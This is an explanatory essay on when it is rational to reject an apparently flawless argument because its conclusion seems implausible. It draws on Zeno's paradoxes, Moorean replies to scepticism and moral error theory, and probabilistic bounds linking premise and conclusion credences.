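# When to reject a seemingly valid argument because its conclusion is implausible

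## What does it mean to reject an argument because of its conclusion?

People sometimes can find no mistake in an argument but still cannot believe its conclusion. Conclusion-based rejection means judging that such an argument must contain a flaw, even though no one has found it yet, because the conclusion is too improbable. In one of the oldest cases, Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that nothing can move.

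Zeno's book is lost, and we know the argument through Aristotle and his commentators. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, the mythical runner Atalanta has to reach a bus stop. Before she gets there she must run half of the way, before that a quarter, before that an eighth, and so on without end. Her run therefore contains infinitely many distances, each of some finite length. Each takes some time to cover. The argument's next step is that infinitely many stretches of time add up to an infinite time, so she never arrives. The same reasoning applies to any moving thing and any distance, so the argument's conclusion is that nothing ever moves.

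Diogenes the Cynic is supposed to have replied to Zeno's argument against motion by silently standing up and walking. He was right that things move, but Zeno belonged to the circle of Parmenides, who taught that all change is an illusion, and a Parmenidean would say that Diogenes had only appeared to walk. Aristotle pointed out that the time of the run can be divided just as the distance can, so that half the distance takes half the time and an eighth takes an eighth. He then saw that this left the same puzzle about time, which would also have infinitely many pieces. He therefore added that the pieces exist only potentially. One could keep dividing the run forever, but an unbroken run does not actually consist of infinitely many separate runs.

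According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zeno's Paradoxes*, scholars generally accepted this treatment until the late nineteenth century, when a different one replaced it. On the modern account, the run does contain infinitely many parts, and the mistake was to suppose that infinitely many finite lengths must have an infinite total. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is exactly 1, in the sense that the running total gets as close to 1 as one likes and never passes it.

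Intuition is a poor guide to infinite sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, where pairing off the terms from the start gives a total of 0, but setting the first 1 aside and pairing off the rest gives 1. Until Augustin-Louis Cauchy worked out a general theory of such sums in the nineteenth century, anyone who called Atalanta's total "obviously" finite was guessing, though correctly.

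Aristotle's replies arguably should have satisfied Zeno by the standards of their time. If so, finding the flaw in Zeno's argument against motion took about a century; otherwise, it took more than two thousand years. Either way, for a long time people who still believed in motion were right but could not say what was wrong with the argument.

### Validity, soundness and credence

An argument's premises are the statements it starts from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the standard definition, that an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. A valid argument can therefore have a false conclusion only if it is unsound. Someone who knows that an argument is valid and that its conclusion is false also knows, without examining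 the premises, that at least one of them is false. Usually, though, people know only that the argument seems valid, so the flaw could as easily be a faulty step as a false premise.

The University of Colorado's *Validity and Soundness*, a handout for students, contains a valid argument of three lines:

1. Every philosophy course is exciting.
2. Every logic course is a philosophy course.
3. So every logic course is exciting.

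A newcomer who trusts both premises reasons forwards to line 3 and signs up for logic. A student who was bored by logic last year reasons backwards from the falsity of line 3 to the conclusion that line 1 or line 2 is false. Logicians call the forward pattern *modus ponens* (A; if A then B; therefore B) and the backward one *modus tollens* (if A then B; not B; therefore not A). The essay *One Man’s Modus Ponens* takes its title from a saying about such cases, that one man's *modus ponens* is another man's *modus tollens*. Both students reason correctly, and they differ only in what they were surer of beforehand. Reasoning backwards doesn't settle which premise to give up. The bored student will probably reject line 1, but at a university where the mathematics department teaches logic, line 2 would be the false one.

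Most beliefs are not all-or-nothing, and a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Validity puts a limit on credences. Every situation in which the premises are all true is one in which the conclusion is true, so the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises taken together. For premises P₁ and P₂ and conclusion C:

P(C) ≥ P(P₁ and P₂) ≥ P(P₁) + P(P₂) − 1

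Suppose a reader gives each of a valid argument's two premises a credence of 0.95. Her credence in the conclusion should then be at least 0.90. If she finds the conclusion absurd and gives it 0.05, her three credences are inconsistent. She can raise her credence in the conclusion to 0.90, lower her credence in the premises until the chance that both are true is no more than 0.05, or settle somewhere between. The inequality shows that she must change something, but which credences she should change depends on how good her reasons were for each. Longer arguments constrain the conclusion less when the credence in each premise is the same. With ten premises at 0.95 each, the minimum credence for the conclusion is only 0.5.

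### Accepting, locating, inferring

A person who cannot immediately find a flaw in an argument can accept its conclusion, find the flaw later, or infer that the argument has a hidden flaw and continue to disbelieve the conclusion.

On the reading that goes back to Plato, Zeno wanted people to accept his conclusion that nothing moves, or at least to see that believing in motion was no less absurd than denying it, as Parmenides did. Scholars still dispute whether Zeno accepted that conclusion himself.

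We can reasonably be much more confident that an argument fails than in any particular explanation of why it fails. Another of Zeno's arguments is an example. Zeno argued that a flying arrow never moves, because at any single moment it fills a space exactly its own size and so is at rest, and time consists of moments. In *Physics*, Aristotle denied that time consists of moments and observed that the conclusion does not follow without that premise. Modern mathematicians accept the premise but reject a different step. Speed is distance divided by time, which for a single instant gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the arrow's covering no distance in an instant does not show that it is at rest.

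Inferring a hidden flaw also has an ancient defence in Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook on debate. Aristotle is generally severe on people who will not concede, and he calls it "ill-temper" to reject a general claim with neither a counterexample nor a counter-argument. Yet he held that the difficulty of solving some arguments against common opinion, including Zeno's, is "no reason for omitting to assert the opposites of these views". Halper (2024), in *Are Zeno's Paradoxes of Motion Fallacies?*, reads the passage the same way: readers who cannot solve Zeno's argument still need not accept that motion is impossible. Philosophers now call this a Moorean response when the belief under attack rests on strong grounds, after G. E. Moore, who defended common sense against sceptics in this way.

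### Countering and invalidating

Aristotle did not think that disbelieving Zeno's conclusion, that motion is impossible, answered his argument. In *Sophistical Refutations*, he wrote that someone might prove "ten thousand times over" that motion is possible and still have no solution, because a solution shows what the argument's falsity depends on.

Gary Drescher draws the same line in his book *Good and Real*, in a passage that *One Man's Modus Ponens* reproduces. He distinguishes countering an argument, which means giving another argument for the opposite conclusion, from invalidating it, which means showing that one of its steps does not follow or that one of its premises is false. Diogenes countered Zeno's argument against motion by walking, and the modern theory of infinite sums invalidated it. Drescher compares the situation to adding up a table of numbers by rows and then by columns.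 If the totals differ, at least one of the additions contains a mistake, but neither the mismatch nor adding the rows again will show where it is.

Invalidating an argument removes one reason for believing its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Countering it gives a reason to disbelieve the conclusion without showing that any step of the argument is wrong. Drescher concludes that a firm rebuttal needs both, and that people who only counter tend to go round in circles, each side restating its own case as if that refuted the other's.

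In practical disputes, countering is often enough. A dictionary of argumentation on the website of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, gives the example of two people choosing a site for a school. One prefers a place where land is cheap, the other a place that would shorten the students' travel time. The second reason weighs against the first without exposing any error in it, since the land is still cheap. But in a dispute about facts, an argument for a false conclusion must contain an error. If Atalanta can reach the bus stop, then something in Zeno's argument is wrong.

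To reject an argument because of its conclusion is to counter it with a case for the opposite conclusion, and to infer that this case is so strong that the argument must contain an invalidating flaw. By Drescher's standard, this rebuttal is unfinished because it doesn't identify the flaw, though the belief it supports may be correct. Stopping there can leave a related false belief uncorrected. A Greek who dismissed Zeno's argument against motion and thought no more about it kept a true belief about motion, but probably also kept the false belief about infinite totals that had made the argument persuasive.

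### Improbable, or only unwelcome

All of this assumes that the conclusion really is improbable, but people also tend to call conclusions improbable when they merely find them strange or dislike them.

Two examples by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, also in *One Man's Modus Ponens*, show the difference between an improbable conclusion and an unfamiliar one. Suppose that a fraction p/q solves the equation x² = 2. Then p² = 2q². The number of times that 2 divides p² is even, as it is for any square, while the number of times that 2 divides 2q² is odd. Since p² and 2q² are equal, some whole number is both even and odd. Now suppose that a number i solves x² = −1. Then i is not positive, negative or 0, since the square of any such number is at least 0. Gowers words the two passages almost identically and ends each by suggesting that such remarkable numbers deserve further study. Mathematicians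 reject the first conclusion and infer that no such fraction exists, but they accept the second conclusion and the number i.

The essay asks whether the usefulness of i is all that justifies the difference. A better justification seems to be that a whole number that is both even and odd contradicts what anyone can prove about whole numbers, while i was only unfamiliar. A number on the ordinary number line must be positive, negative or zero, but nobody had said that i was on that line.

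It is harder to recognise that a conclusion is merely unwelcome when you are the one rejecting it. Rossi, writing in 1987 about research on social programmes, described a school of evaluators who had turned against experimental methods. Rigorous evaluations kept finding that most programmes had no measurable effect. Rossi thought these evaluators turned against the methods because they found this hard to accept and inferred that the methods must be defective. He agreed that the methods had real deficiencies, but he was not convinced that an unwelcome result was evidence of them.

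The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed experiments in which a Mrs Stewart seemed to show extrasensory perception. He gave her powers a probability above zero, but he judged each of several other explanations for the reports more probable than telepathy, including errors in the record, a concealed mirror and the omission of her bad days. Someone who longed for telepathy to be real could check these reasons for disbelief and accept them. Jaynes also remarked that educated people scorn miracles while the uneducated seem to prefer them. His calculation doesn't depend on this point about status, since a concealed mirror would have been no less likely if all Mrs Stewart's admirers had been professors.

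Independent evidence is a more useful test than strength of conviction for deciding whether to reject an argument because of its conclusion. Such evidence bears on the conclusion without depending on the argument being tested or on dislike of where it leads. Belief in motion easily passes this test because we see things move, though not for someone who, like Parmenides, already distrusts the senses altogether. Relying on conviction can permit too much. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga compares a Christian who believes in the resurrection despite biology to a defendant who remembers being innocent despite convincing evidence of guilt. In a review, Thomas Nagel noted that Plantinga gives the same permission to believers who take the biblical chronology literally, and thought Plantinga should want to avoid that consequence.

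One way of rejecting an argument avoids much of this difficulty because it does not rely on the disputed conclusion. An argument proves too much if its form, applied to another case, yields a conclusion known to be false. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of the claim that nobody can be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. It is equally impossible to disprove the existence of Bigfoot, so by the same reasoning nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. Believers and atheists can agree that this is absurd without first conceding anything about God. As readers noted beneath the post, this method shows that an argument has a flaw but not where the flaw is. It also depends on the two cases being alike. One reader objected that people can test alleged Bigfoot hair and footprints, and that no such test exists for a deity. If that difference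 matters to the argument, the comparison fails.

The Gödelian argument holds that Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof show that human minds are not machines. It is a good test case because most experts rejected it but disagreed about where it goes wrong, much as Aristotle and modern thinkers disagreed about the error in Zeno's arrow argument. Abstract arguments for and against AI catastrophe, in which AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, pose the same problem, and here people may have to act before anyone has settled which premise is false.

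## Can it be rational to reject an argument in which no flaw has been found?

Philosophers have debated this question mostly in connection with scepticism, the view that people know far less than they think they do. The usual starting point is G. E. Moore's "Four Forms of Scepticism", a lecture he gave in America during the Second World War. It first appeared in print in a posthumous volume of his papers, which The Spectator's *Further Proof* (1959) reviewed. In it Moore answered an argument of Bertrand Russell's that nobody knows for certain such things as that this is a pencil or that you are conscious. According to Moore, the argument needs four assumptions:

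1. Nobody knows such things immediately.
2. They do not follow logically from anything that people do know immediately.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, belief in such things must rest on an argument from analogy or past experience.
4. Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain knowledge.

*Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (McPherson 2009) quotes Moore's reply that it seemed more certain to him that he knew this was a pencil than that any one of the four assumptions was true, "let alone all four". Moore agreed with the first three, so he had to reject the fourth, but he did not explain how an argument from past experience could ever give certainty. He also held that it was rational to be more certain about the pencil, not merely that he felt that way. He asked how anyone was to decide which of two things it is rational to be more certain of, but did not answer.

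Several later philosophers answered sceptics in the same way. David Lewis used the term "Moorean fact" for anything that we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. D. M. Armstrong allowed that philosophers may still not have fully understood Zeno's arguments, but held that those arguments should persuade nobody that things do not move. Kit Fine wrote that, for Mooreans, the plausibility of ordinary beliefs is enough reason to think that a sceptic's argument contains a mistake, even when nobody can say what it is. William Lycan defended Moore against his critics by treating the dispute as a comparison of plausibility. On this view, someone who finds the denial of a valid argument's conclusion more plausible than its premises can reject a premise.

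Moore examined Russell's argument before comparing its assumptions with his belief about the pencil. Lewis's definition is a much bolder claim because it covers every philosophical argument, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Kelly's search for a rule

Thomas Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, sides with Moore but asks what entitles anyone to prefer common sense to a sceptical argument. Suppose a reader has checked such an argument carefully and found no flaw. There may be none, or she may have missed one. People do overlook flaws, and what she knows about the conclusion helps her judge how likely it is that she has done so here.

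In everyday life, people often have good reason not to accept a conclusion even when they have found no flaw in the reasoning behind it. In an example from McPherson, two people add up their shares of a restaurant bill and get different results. If both know that one of them is much better at sums, they can accept her figure without looking for the other's mistake. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne 2013) describes a woman who understands a conclusive argument but has excellent, though misleading, evidence that she has accidentally taken peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus. She may rationally withhold assent, because she has reason to doubt that she has understood the argument. Unlike Moore's doubt, which came from what he knew about the pencil, hers comes from what she believes about her own state.

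None of this shows that people should keep their ordinary beliefs when an argument conflicts with them. Showing that requires a rule that favours such beliefs, and Kelly tests several.

Lewis's definition suggests that we should keep whatever we know better than the premises of the argument against it. But if the sceptic is right, the ordinary belief is not knowledge, so anyone who applies the rule has already assumed that the sceptic's argument fails. The rule is also too broad. If a man knows what he had for breakfast, any valid argument to the contrary has a false premise, so nobody knows all its premises. Every piece of knowledge would then count as a Moorean fact, and the rule would not help someone who was unsure whether she knew something.

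The rule of keeping whichever claim is more plausible is ambiguous, because "plausible" can describe how a claim strikes people at first or how it stands after they have weighed everything. In the first sense, the rule is bad advice. People who first heard of atoms would have followed it by continuing to believe that a brick contains no empty space. In the second sense, it only requires people to believe what the evidence best supports, which a sceptic can accept. "More certain" is ambiguous in a similar way, since it can refer to how sure someone feels or how sure they are entitled to feel.

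People can at least apply a rule based on confidence, because they usually know which of two claims they are more confident of. But confidence can come from wishful thinking, and McPherson objects that such a rule would vindicate people in denial.

Kelly raises a further difficulty for people who reject arguments too easily. A person's confidence in a belief may have rested partly on the expectation that no strong argument existed against it. Suppose a woman is almost sure that a herbal remedy works, partly because she assumes she would have heard any good case against it, and then she hears one. She cannot simply weigh the argument against her earlier confidence, because that confidence depended partly on there being no such argument. Learning that the argument exists is new evidence, even before she has decided whether its premises are true. If she instead uses her confidence after hearing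 the argument, following the rule just means keeping whatever view she has reached by then.

This difficulty hardly affects Moore's belief that his pencil exists. He could see the pencil, and his belief never depended on a guess about what philosophers might say. Sceptical arguments are also so familiar that another one is not very surprising. The difficulty matters far more for beliefs on abstract questions, where a large part of a person's grounds is often that they have never met a good argument against the belief.

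Kelly settles on the rule that a Moorean response is good when it is more reasonable to keep the ordinary belief than to accept all the sceptic's premises. He calls this rule "close to trivial" and looks for something more substantial in the way philosophers test principles against cases. A particularist starts with clear cases of knowledge and judges general principles about knowledge by how well they fit those cases. John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium is less one-sided. It starts from considered judgments, looks for principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they cohere.

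Philosophers already reject principles because of counterexamples. Many held that knowledge is justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier described a couple of cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Most then gave up the principle. Russell's fourth assumption conflicts with nearly everything people ordinarily count as certain knowledge about the world around them. A sceptic who insists on keeping the assumption anyway is treating principles as if no number of cases could count against them. Kelly thinks this method does not survive scrutiny once it is made explicit.

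McPherson doubts that reflective equilibrium can do what Kelly wants from it. The method might describe how a person would in fact adjust her beliefs after hearing every argument. But Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out that ordinary reasoners endorse the gambler's fallacy, the idea that after a run of reds black is due, and some might go on endorsing it whatever anyone told them. An astrologer might likewise keep all his beliefs through any amount of criticism without being any more justified in them. If the method instead describes how a person ought to adjust her beliefs, it again amounts to little more than following the total evidence. The objection doesn't defeat all of Kelly's case, since the sceptic still has no reason to give principles automatic priority over cases. But cases don't get automatic priority either, so someone who relies on them needs grounds for thinking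 that her judgments about them are any good.

### Is the Moorean response dogmatic?

Moore's critics have often called his reply dogmatic. Lycan credits the charge to Peter Unger, who argued that nobody ever has a right to hold a belief come what may. *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments* (Scarfone 2020) collects similar complaints. Laurence BonJour objected that Moore's approach rules out even weak forms of scepticism before inquiry has begun, and Richard Joyce called it an affront to the anti-dogmatic tradition of Western philosophy since Descartes.

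Saul Kripke turned the worry into a paradox, which Gilbert Harman published in his book *Thought* (1973). Suppose a student knows that the library closes at eight.

1. Since it does close at eight, any evidence that it closes earlier is misleading.
2. The student can work this out, so she knows that any such evidence is misleading.
3. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
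4. So she should disregard anything that anyone may ever tell her about the library's closing earlier.

Hardly anyone accepts line 4. If a notice on the door says seven, she should reconsider. So the paradox is itself an argument that people reject because of its conclusion, and philosophers have disagreed about where it goes wrong.

Harman's answer was that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Even if the notice is a prank and the library really closes at eight, the student no longer knows the closing time once she has read the notice, so she no longer knows that the notice is misleading. Roy Sorensen traced the problem to the conditional claim that if there is evidence against her belief, it is misleading. She may know this while she expects to find no such evidence, but she stops knowing it once she finds some. This resembles Kelly's point about confidence that rests on not expecting a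 strong counter-argument.

On either answer, Moore has to weigh Russell's argument and find that his belief that this is a pencil is still better supported than the argument's assumptions, which is roughly what he did. He may not skip that step by reasoning that he knows this is a pencil, so the argument must be misleading. A person who used Lewis's definition to dismiss arguments without considering them would be open to Unger's charge. She could still predict, from the long record of failed sceptical arguments, that the next one will fail too, and decide not to spend time on it, while remaining free to change her mind.

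Sampson, in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory*, defends the Moorean response in this modest form. No belief is protected, and each must be weighed against the particular argument that challenges it. Sampson also answers the complaint that Moore begs the question by using a premise that can be true only if the sceptic is wrong. The reply is that people comparing two arguments must consider both, and neither gains an advantage by coming first. The same belief can be a good reason to reject one argument but not another. McPherson observes that the solidity of a brick might have been a good answer to flimsy speculative metaphysics, but it was no answer to atomic physics, which had experimental support.

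### What to think of the premises

Someone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument may have to do more than say that one of its premises is unproven. *Why undermining evolutionary debunkers is not enough* (del Rio 2021) illustrates this with an argument about a coin game: if the coin lands heads, you win; the coin lands heads; so you win. Before the toss, a player who knows the rule should suspend judgment about whether the coin will land heads. It would be incoherent for her also to believe that she will lose. If an oracle told her that she would lose, she would learn that the coin was not going to land heads, and would no longer be suspending judgment.

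Del Rio generalises this into the rule that, for a short valid argument, it is irrational to believe all the premises but one, suspend judgment on that one, and disbelieve the conclusion. People break the rule when they confuse undermining a premise with refuting it. Suppose a scientist tells you that every star has exactly one twin, and you conclude that the number of stars is even. She then admits she was joking. Her admission removes your reason for thinking the number is even without giving you a reason to think it is odd.

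The rule does not hold for very long arguments. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, you can believe of each ticket that it will lose and still reject the conclusion that they all will. Del Rio explains why length matters by adding up the uncertainty of the premises, where the uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus your credence in it. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the total uncertainty of its premises, which restates the earlier inequality for credences. If one premise is certain and the other has a credence of 0.5, the conclusion must have a credence of at least 0.5. Small doubts about the premises can add up to near-certainty that the conclusion is false when there are a thousand premises, but not when there are only two.

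This arithmetic shows when Moore can coherently infer that Russell's argument has a hidden flaw. If his credence that he knows this is a pencil is 0.99, his doubts about Russell's four assumptions must total at least 0.99. He could meet this condition by giving each assumption a credence of 0.75. He would then think each one probably true but be almost sure that they are not all true, without needing to know which is false. If the argument had only two premises, his credences in them could not average much more than 0.5. Someone who remains very convinced of both premises of such an argument therefore cannot coherently dismiss its conclusion.

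Del Rio's rule does not count against Moorean responses as such. A Moorean treats the strong grounds for denying the conclusion as a reason to disbelieve the premises, or at least to disbelieve that they are all true, rather than just suspending judgment.

### Beyond everyday facts: the case of morality

Moore never used this kind of reply in ethics, but some later philosophers have used it against moral error theory. Error theory holds that moral judgments are meant to state facts but that there are no moral facts, so nothing is really wrong. The Moorean reply is that torturing innocent children for fun is wrong, so error theory is false. Most people are as sure that such torture is wrong as they are of almost anything.

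McPherson thinks the reply is much weaker here than against scepticism about the external world, and explains why by proposing an answer to Moore's question about which of two things it is rational to be more certain of. Confidence is some evidence that a belief has good support, but other signs count too. The table applies these signs to four ordinary beliefs, each of which conflicts with a theory. The theory in the third column holds that only things without parts exist, so there are no tables, only particles arranged like tables.

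| | I have hands, against scepticism about the external world | This brick is solid throughout, against atomic physics | This table exists, against the view that only partless things exist | Torture for fun is wrong, against moral error theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the ordinary belief | Very high | High before modern physics | High | Very high |
| Support for the theory outside philosophy | Almost none | Little at first | Almost none | Some |
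| Beliefs that the theory would change | Nearly all beliefs about the world | Beliefs about solidity | Many, but only slightly | All moral beliefs, few others |
| Effect on trusted methods of inquiry | Undermines most of them | The methods favour the theory | Little | Little |
| Explanations of how people could be mistaken | None with specific evidence | A clear one | A plausible one | Many |

The belief about hands does well on nearly every row. The belief about the brick fails because physics supports the rival view and because people easily mistake having no visible holes for having no empty space. McPherson thinks the reply about the table also fails, because we may mistake our certainty that there is a table rather than nothing for certainty that there is a table rather than particles arranged like one. Some philosophers told McPherson they found the reply about the table convincing,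 and anyone who agrees with them should also find the moral reply more convincing.

The last row weakens the moral case most. J. L. Mackie argued that people's moral judgments reflect the ways of life they take part in, which would explain why societies disagree so much. Experimenters have found that inducing disgust somewhat affects people's moral judgments. Gilbert Harman suggested that people think it worse to harm others than to refuse them help because of a tacit bargain between rich and poor, in which everyone gained from a ban on harming but the rich had little to gain from a duty to help. McPherson does not claim that these explanations are correct. They only need to be credible enough to reduce how much we can rely on moral certainty.

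Sampson replies that the arguments for error theory are weaker still. In Jonas Olson's version, morality requires facts that count in favour of actions regardless of what anyone wants, and such facts are too strange to exist. Olson says he can give no further argument for the claim that these facts are strange, which he calls metaphysical bedrock. Philosophers disagree about both premises, while almost everyone, including most error theorists on first reflection, finds it obvious that it is wrong to stab someone for interrupting you. This comparison of premises heavily favours the Moorean.

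Olson has a reply that does not depend on these premises. He argues that natural selection favoured keeping promises and caring for kin, and that moral thinking developed to enforce such behaviour, so moral claims would seem obvious to us even if none were true. Sampson answers that philosophers have reached a stalemate about arguments of this sort. He also offers the premise that a vivid memory of eating toast for breakfast is a reason to believe that one ate toast. Olson's explanation does not easily apply to this premise, because people did not need to evolve feelings of guilt about ignoring such reasons. If the premise is true, there are facts about what people have reason to believe. That would not show that anything is morally wrong, but it would undercut Olson's case for saying that nothing is, since he rejects reasons for belief as equally strange.

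The appeal to a stalemate is less convincing. Del Rio discusses philosophers who seem to argue only that science has not established the evolutionary claim, but who still believe they have moral knowledge. If they have no other argument, they should be undecided about whether they have that knowledge. Del Rio borrows an example from Michael Bergmann, in which a visitor to a factory sees red-looking widgets on a conveyor belt. Another visitor asks whether the widgets are red or only lit by a red lamp. If the first visitor has no idea, she should stop believing that they are red, although nobody has shown that there is a lamp.

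Scarfone thinks this kind of challenge separates error theory from Zeno's argument. Things that seem true deserve belief until someone gives a reason to doubt them, just as a defendant is presumed innocent until the prosecution makes its case. Error theorists argue against moral appearances and explain why people would have them even if they were false. A Moorean who then repeats that some things are simply wrong is like a defence lawyer who answers the evidence by restating the presumption of innocence. Zeno did not explain why things would seem to move if they did not, so the ordinary reply to him still works.

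Scarfone's test needs a limit, because explanations of error are easy to invent. A demon who deceives everyone, for example, would explain any false belief. McPherson requires some positive reason to accept the explanation, which rules out the demon because there is no evidence for it. But there is some evidence for the evolutionary and social explanations of moral belief, though how much of morality they explain is still disputed.

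People can also check a belief about a pencil by touching it, asking someone else or taking a photograph. A determined sceptic will doubt all of these checks, but the ordinary causes of error differ from one to another. Moral beliefs have fewer such checks, because people mostly test one moral judgment against others. The conviction that torture for fun is wrong can still reasonably outweigh a poorly supported argument about which facts are too strange to exist, but it would have much less force against a well-supported account of why people would hold it whether or not it was true.

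## How far should an apparently flawless argument move a belief?

An argument may give a person reason to believe its conclusion more than she did before, even if she still disbelieves it. She may also have to trust the premises less. Del Rio's arithmetic limits how she can divide the change between them, because the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first recognising the importance of this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces the theorem to work by Patrick Suppes in 1966.

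Edgington uses a matchbox to prove that confidence in the premises of a valid argument limits how much you can doubt its conclusion. Suppose you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. Two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, represent these premises in a box of length 1. Their combined length is 1.7, so to fit lengthwise they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap represents the chance that both premises are true. Whenever both are true, Mary gets a higher mark than Sue, so you must be at least 70% sure of that too. A third premise can be added by treating the overlap as a single match and repeating the step.

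If a valid argument has six premises, each with a credence of 0.95 and so an uncertainty of 0.05, the uncertainties add up to 0.30 and the conclusion must have a credence of at least 0.70. If a reader instead has a credence of 0.99 that the conclusion is false, the six uncertainties must add up to at least 0.99. That is an average of at least 0.165 each, so at least one premise must have a credence of 0.835 or lower.

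A person can be nearly certain that an argument contains a mistake and still think each premise probably true, as Moore did with Russell's assumptions. Suppose she initially treats the argument's six premises as independent and gives each a credence of 0.95. The chance that all six are true is then about 0.735, and the chance that at least one is false is about 0.265. If she learns for certain that at least one is false, her doubt about each premise rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.265, or about 0.19, so her credence in each is still about 0.81.

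Her doubts about the premises are no longer independent, though. If she later confirmed five of them, she would have to reject the sixth. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that a conclusion is as uncertain as the bound allows only when the premises depend on each other to an extreme degree. They thought this unusual, since we normally treat premises as separate pieces of information. But a person who infers a hidden flaw from a false conclusion is in roughly this position, because she believes that at least one premise is wrong without knowing which. If she still treated the six premises as independent, giving the conclusion a credence of 0.01 would require lowering at least one premise to about 0.46 or lower.

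The bound also assumes that the argument is valid. If Mary and John are playing tennis instead of taking a test, you can be 90% sure Mary will beat John and 80% sure John will beat Sue, and still think Sue will beat Mary. Someone who is unsure whether an argument is valid can treat its validity as another premise. With six premises at 0.95 and a credence of 0.95 that the conclusion follows from them, the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.70 to 0.65.

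Adding up doubts can also make an argument look weaker than it is. In an example from Adams and Levine, 629 of 1,000 people surveyed by telephone say they are Democrats, and each report is assumed to have a 1% chance of being wrong. The claim that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports, so the bound guarantees it no credence above zero. The claim that at least 600 are Democrats is still true if 29 of the 629 reports are false, and their formula for such cases guarantees it a minimum credence of about 0.79.

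Engineers have met the same problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend their earlier method of adding up doubts for general use. It gave very low confidence in almost any long argument and took little account of how the parts supported one another. Testing a program and analysing its code may each catch faults that the other misses, but the sum counts the analysis only as another source of doubt. A critic can also misuse the sum by splitting one step of an argument into many smaller ones and giving each as much doubt as the original step deserved.

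### How a proof can be news

In standard probability theory, this bound holds for every valid argument, including those nobody has thought of. A perfectly coherent reasoner's credences would therefore already reflect every proof, so she could learn nothing from a proof.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is true in every possible situation, so it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim must be at least as probable as anything it follows from. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, although most people who have not calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%.

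In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement: people have to respect an implication only once they know about it. By this standard, a reader makes no mistake if she gives six premises a probability of 0.95 each and gives 0.01 to a conclusion she doesn't know they imply. When someone shows her the proof, she learns that the premises imply the conclusion, even though she has observed nothing new about the world. She then has to change at least one of these probabilities.

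Hacking's proposal leaves open what she should think before she sees the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's credence is the price at which she will buy or sell that share. Her credences are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from her over time. If she priced "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for digit after digit, a trader could make such profits by selling her those shares, so her prices must settle near 10 cents long before she can calculate the digits.

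*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why Garrabrant and colleagues did not use a simpler market that pays out only when someone proves a statement. Prices in that market would measure the chance that a statement is provable, so a statement that nobody can prove or refute would be worthless, and so would its negation. In the system they used instead, the prices of a statement and its negation come to add up to $1 even if neither is provable.

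The method is of little practical help to someone reading an argument. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed amount, they were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by 2. They ask how much more confident they should have become, but no one could work out a figure from their theory in practice. For real arguments, people have to estimate the strength of the evidence themselves.

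### No flaw found

When careful readers have looked for a flaw in an argument and not found one, that is one piece of evidence for its conclusion. Suppose you gave the conclusion a credence of 1% before you heard the argument. Suppose also that an argument like this one would survive such an examination 60% of the time if its conclusion were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The 60% figure is well below 100% because people also give bad arguments for true conclusions.

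In 10,000 cases like this, the conclusion would be true in 100, and 60 of those arguments would survive. It would be false in the other 9,900, and 990 of those arguments would survive. Of the 1,050 survivors, 60 have true conclusions, so your credence should rise from 1% to about 5.7%. The conclusion is still very likely false, but it is nearly six times as probable as you thought before.

If the readers were thorough enough to let through only 0.01% of arguments for false conclusions, about one of the 9,900 would survive. Roughly 60 of the 61 surviving arguments would then have true conclusions, so your credence should be about 98%.

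Both calculations use the same prior and the same observation, that nobody found a flaw. They differ in the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio is 6 with the ordinary readers and 6,000 with the thorough ones. The quality of the checking therefore matters as much as the prior, and calling a conclusion improbable accounts only for the prior. The prior still counts, since a ratio of 6,000 would raise a conclusion that began at one in a million only to about 0.6%. A prior of exactly zero would never move, whatever the checking. If arguments for false conclusions survived checking as often as arguments for true ones, the ratio would be 1 and survival would be no evidence. Scott Alexander thinks convincingness can sometimes work this way.

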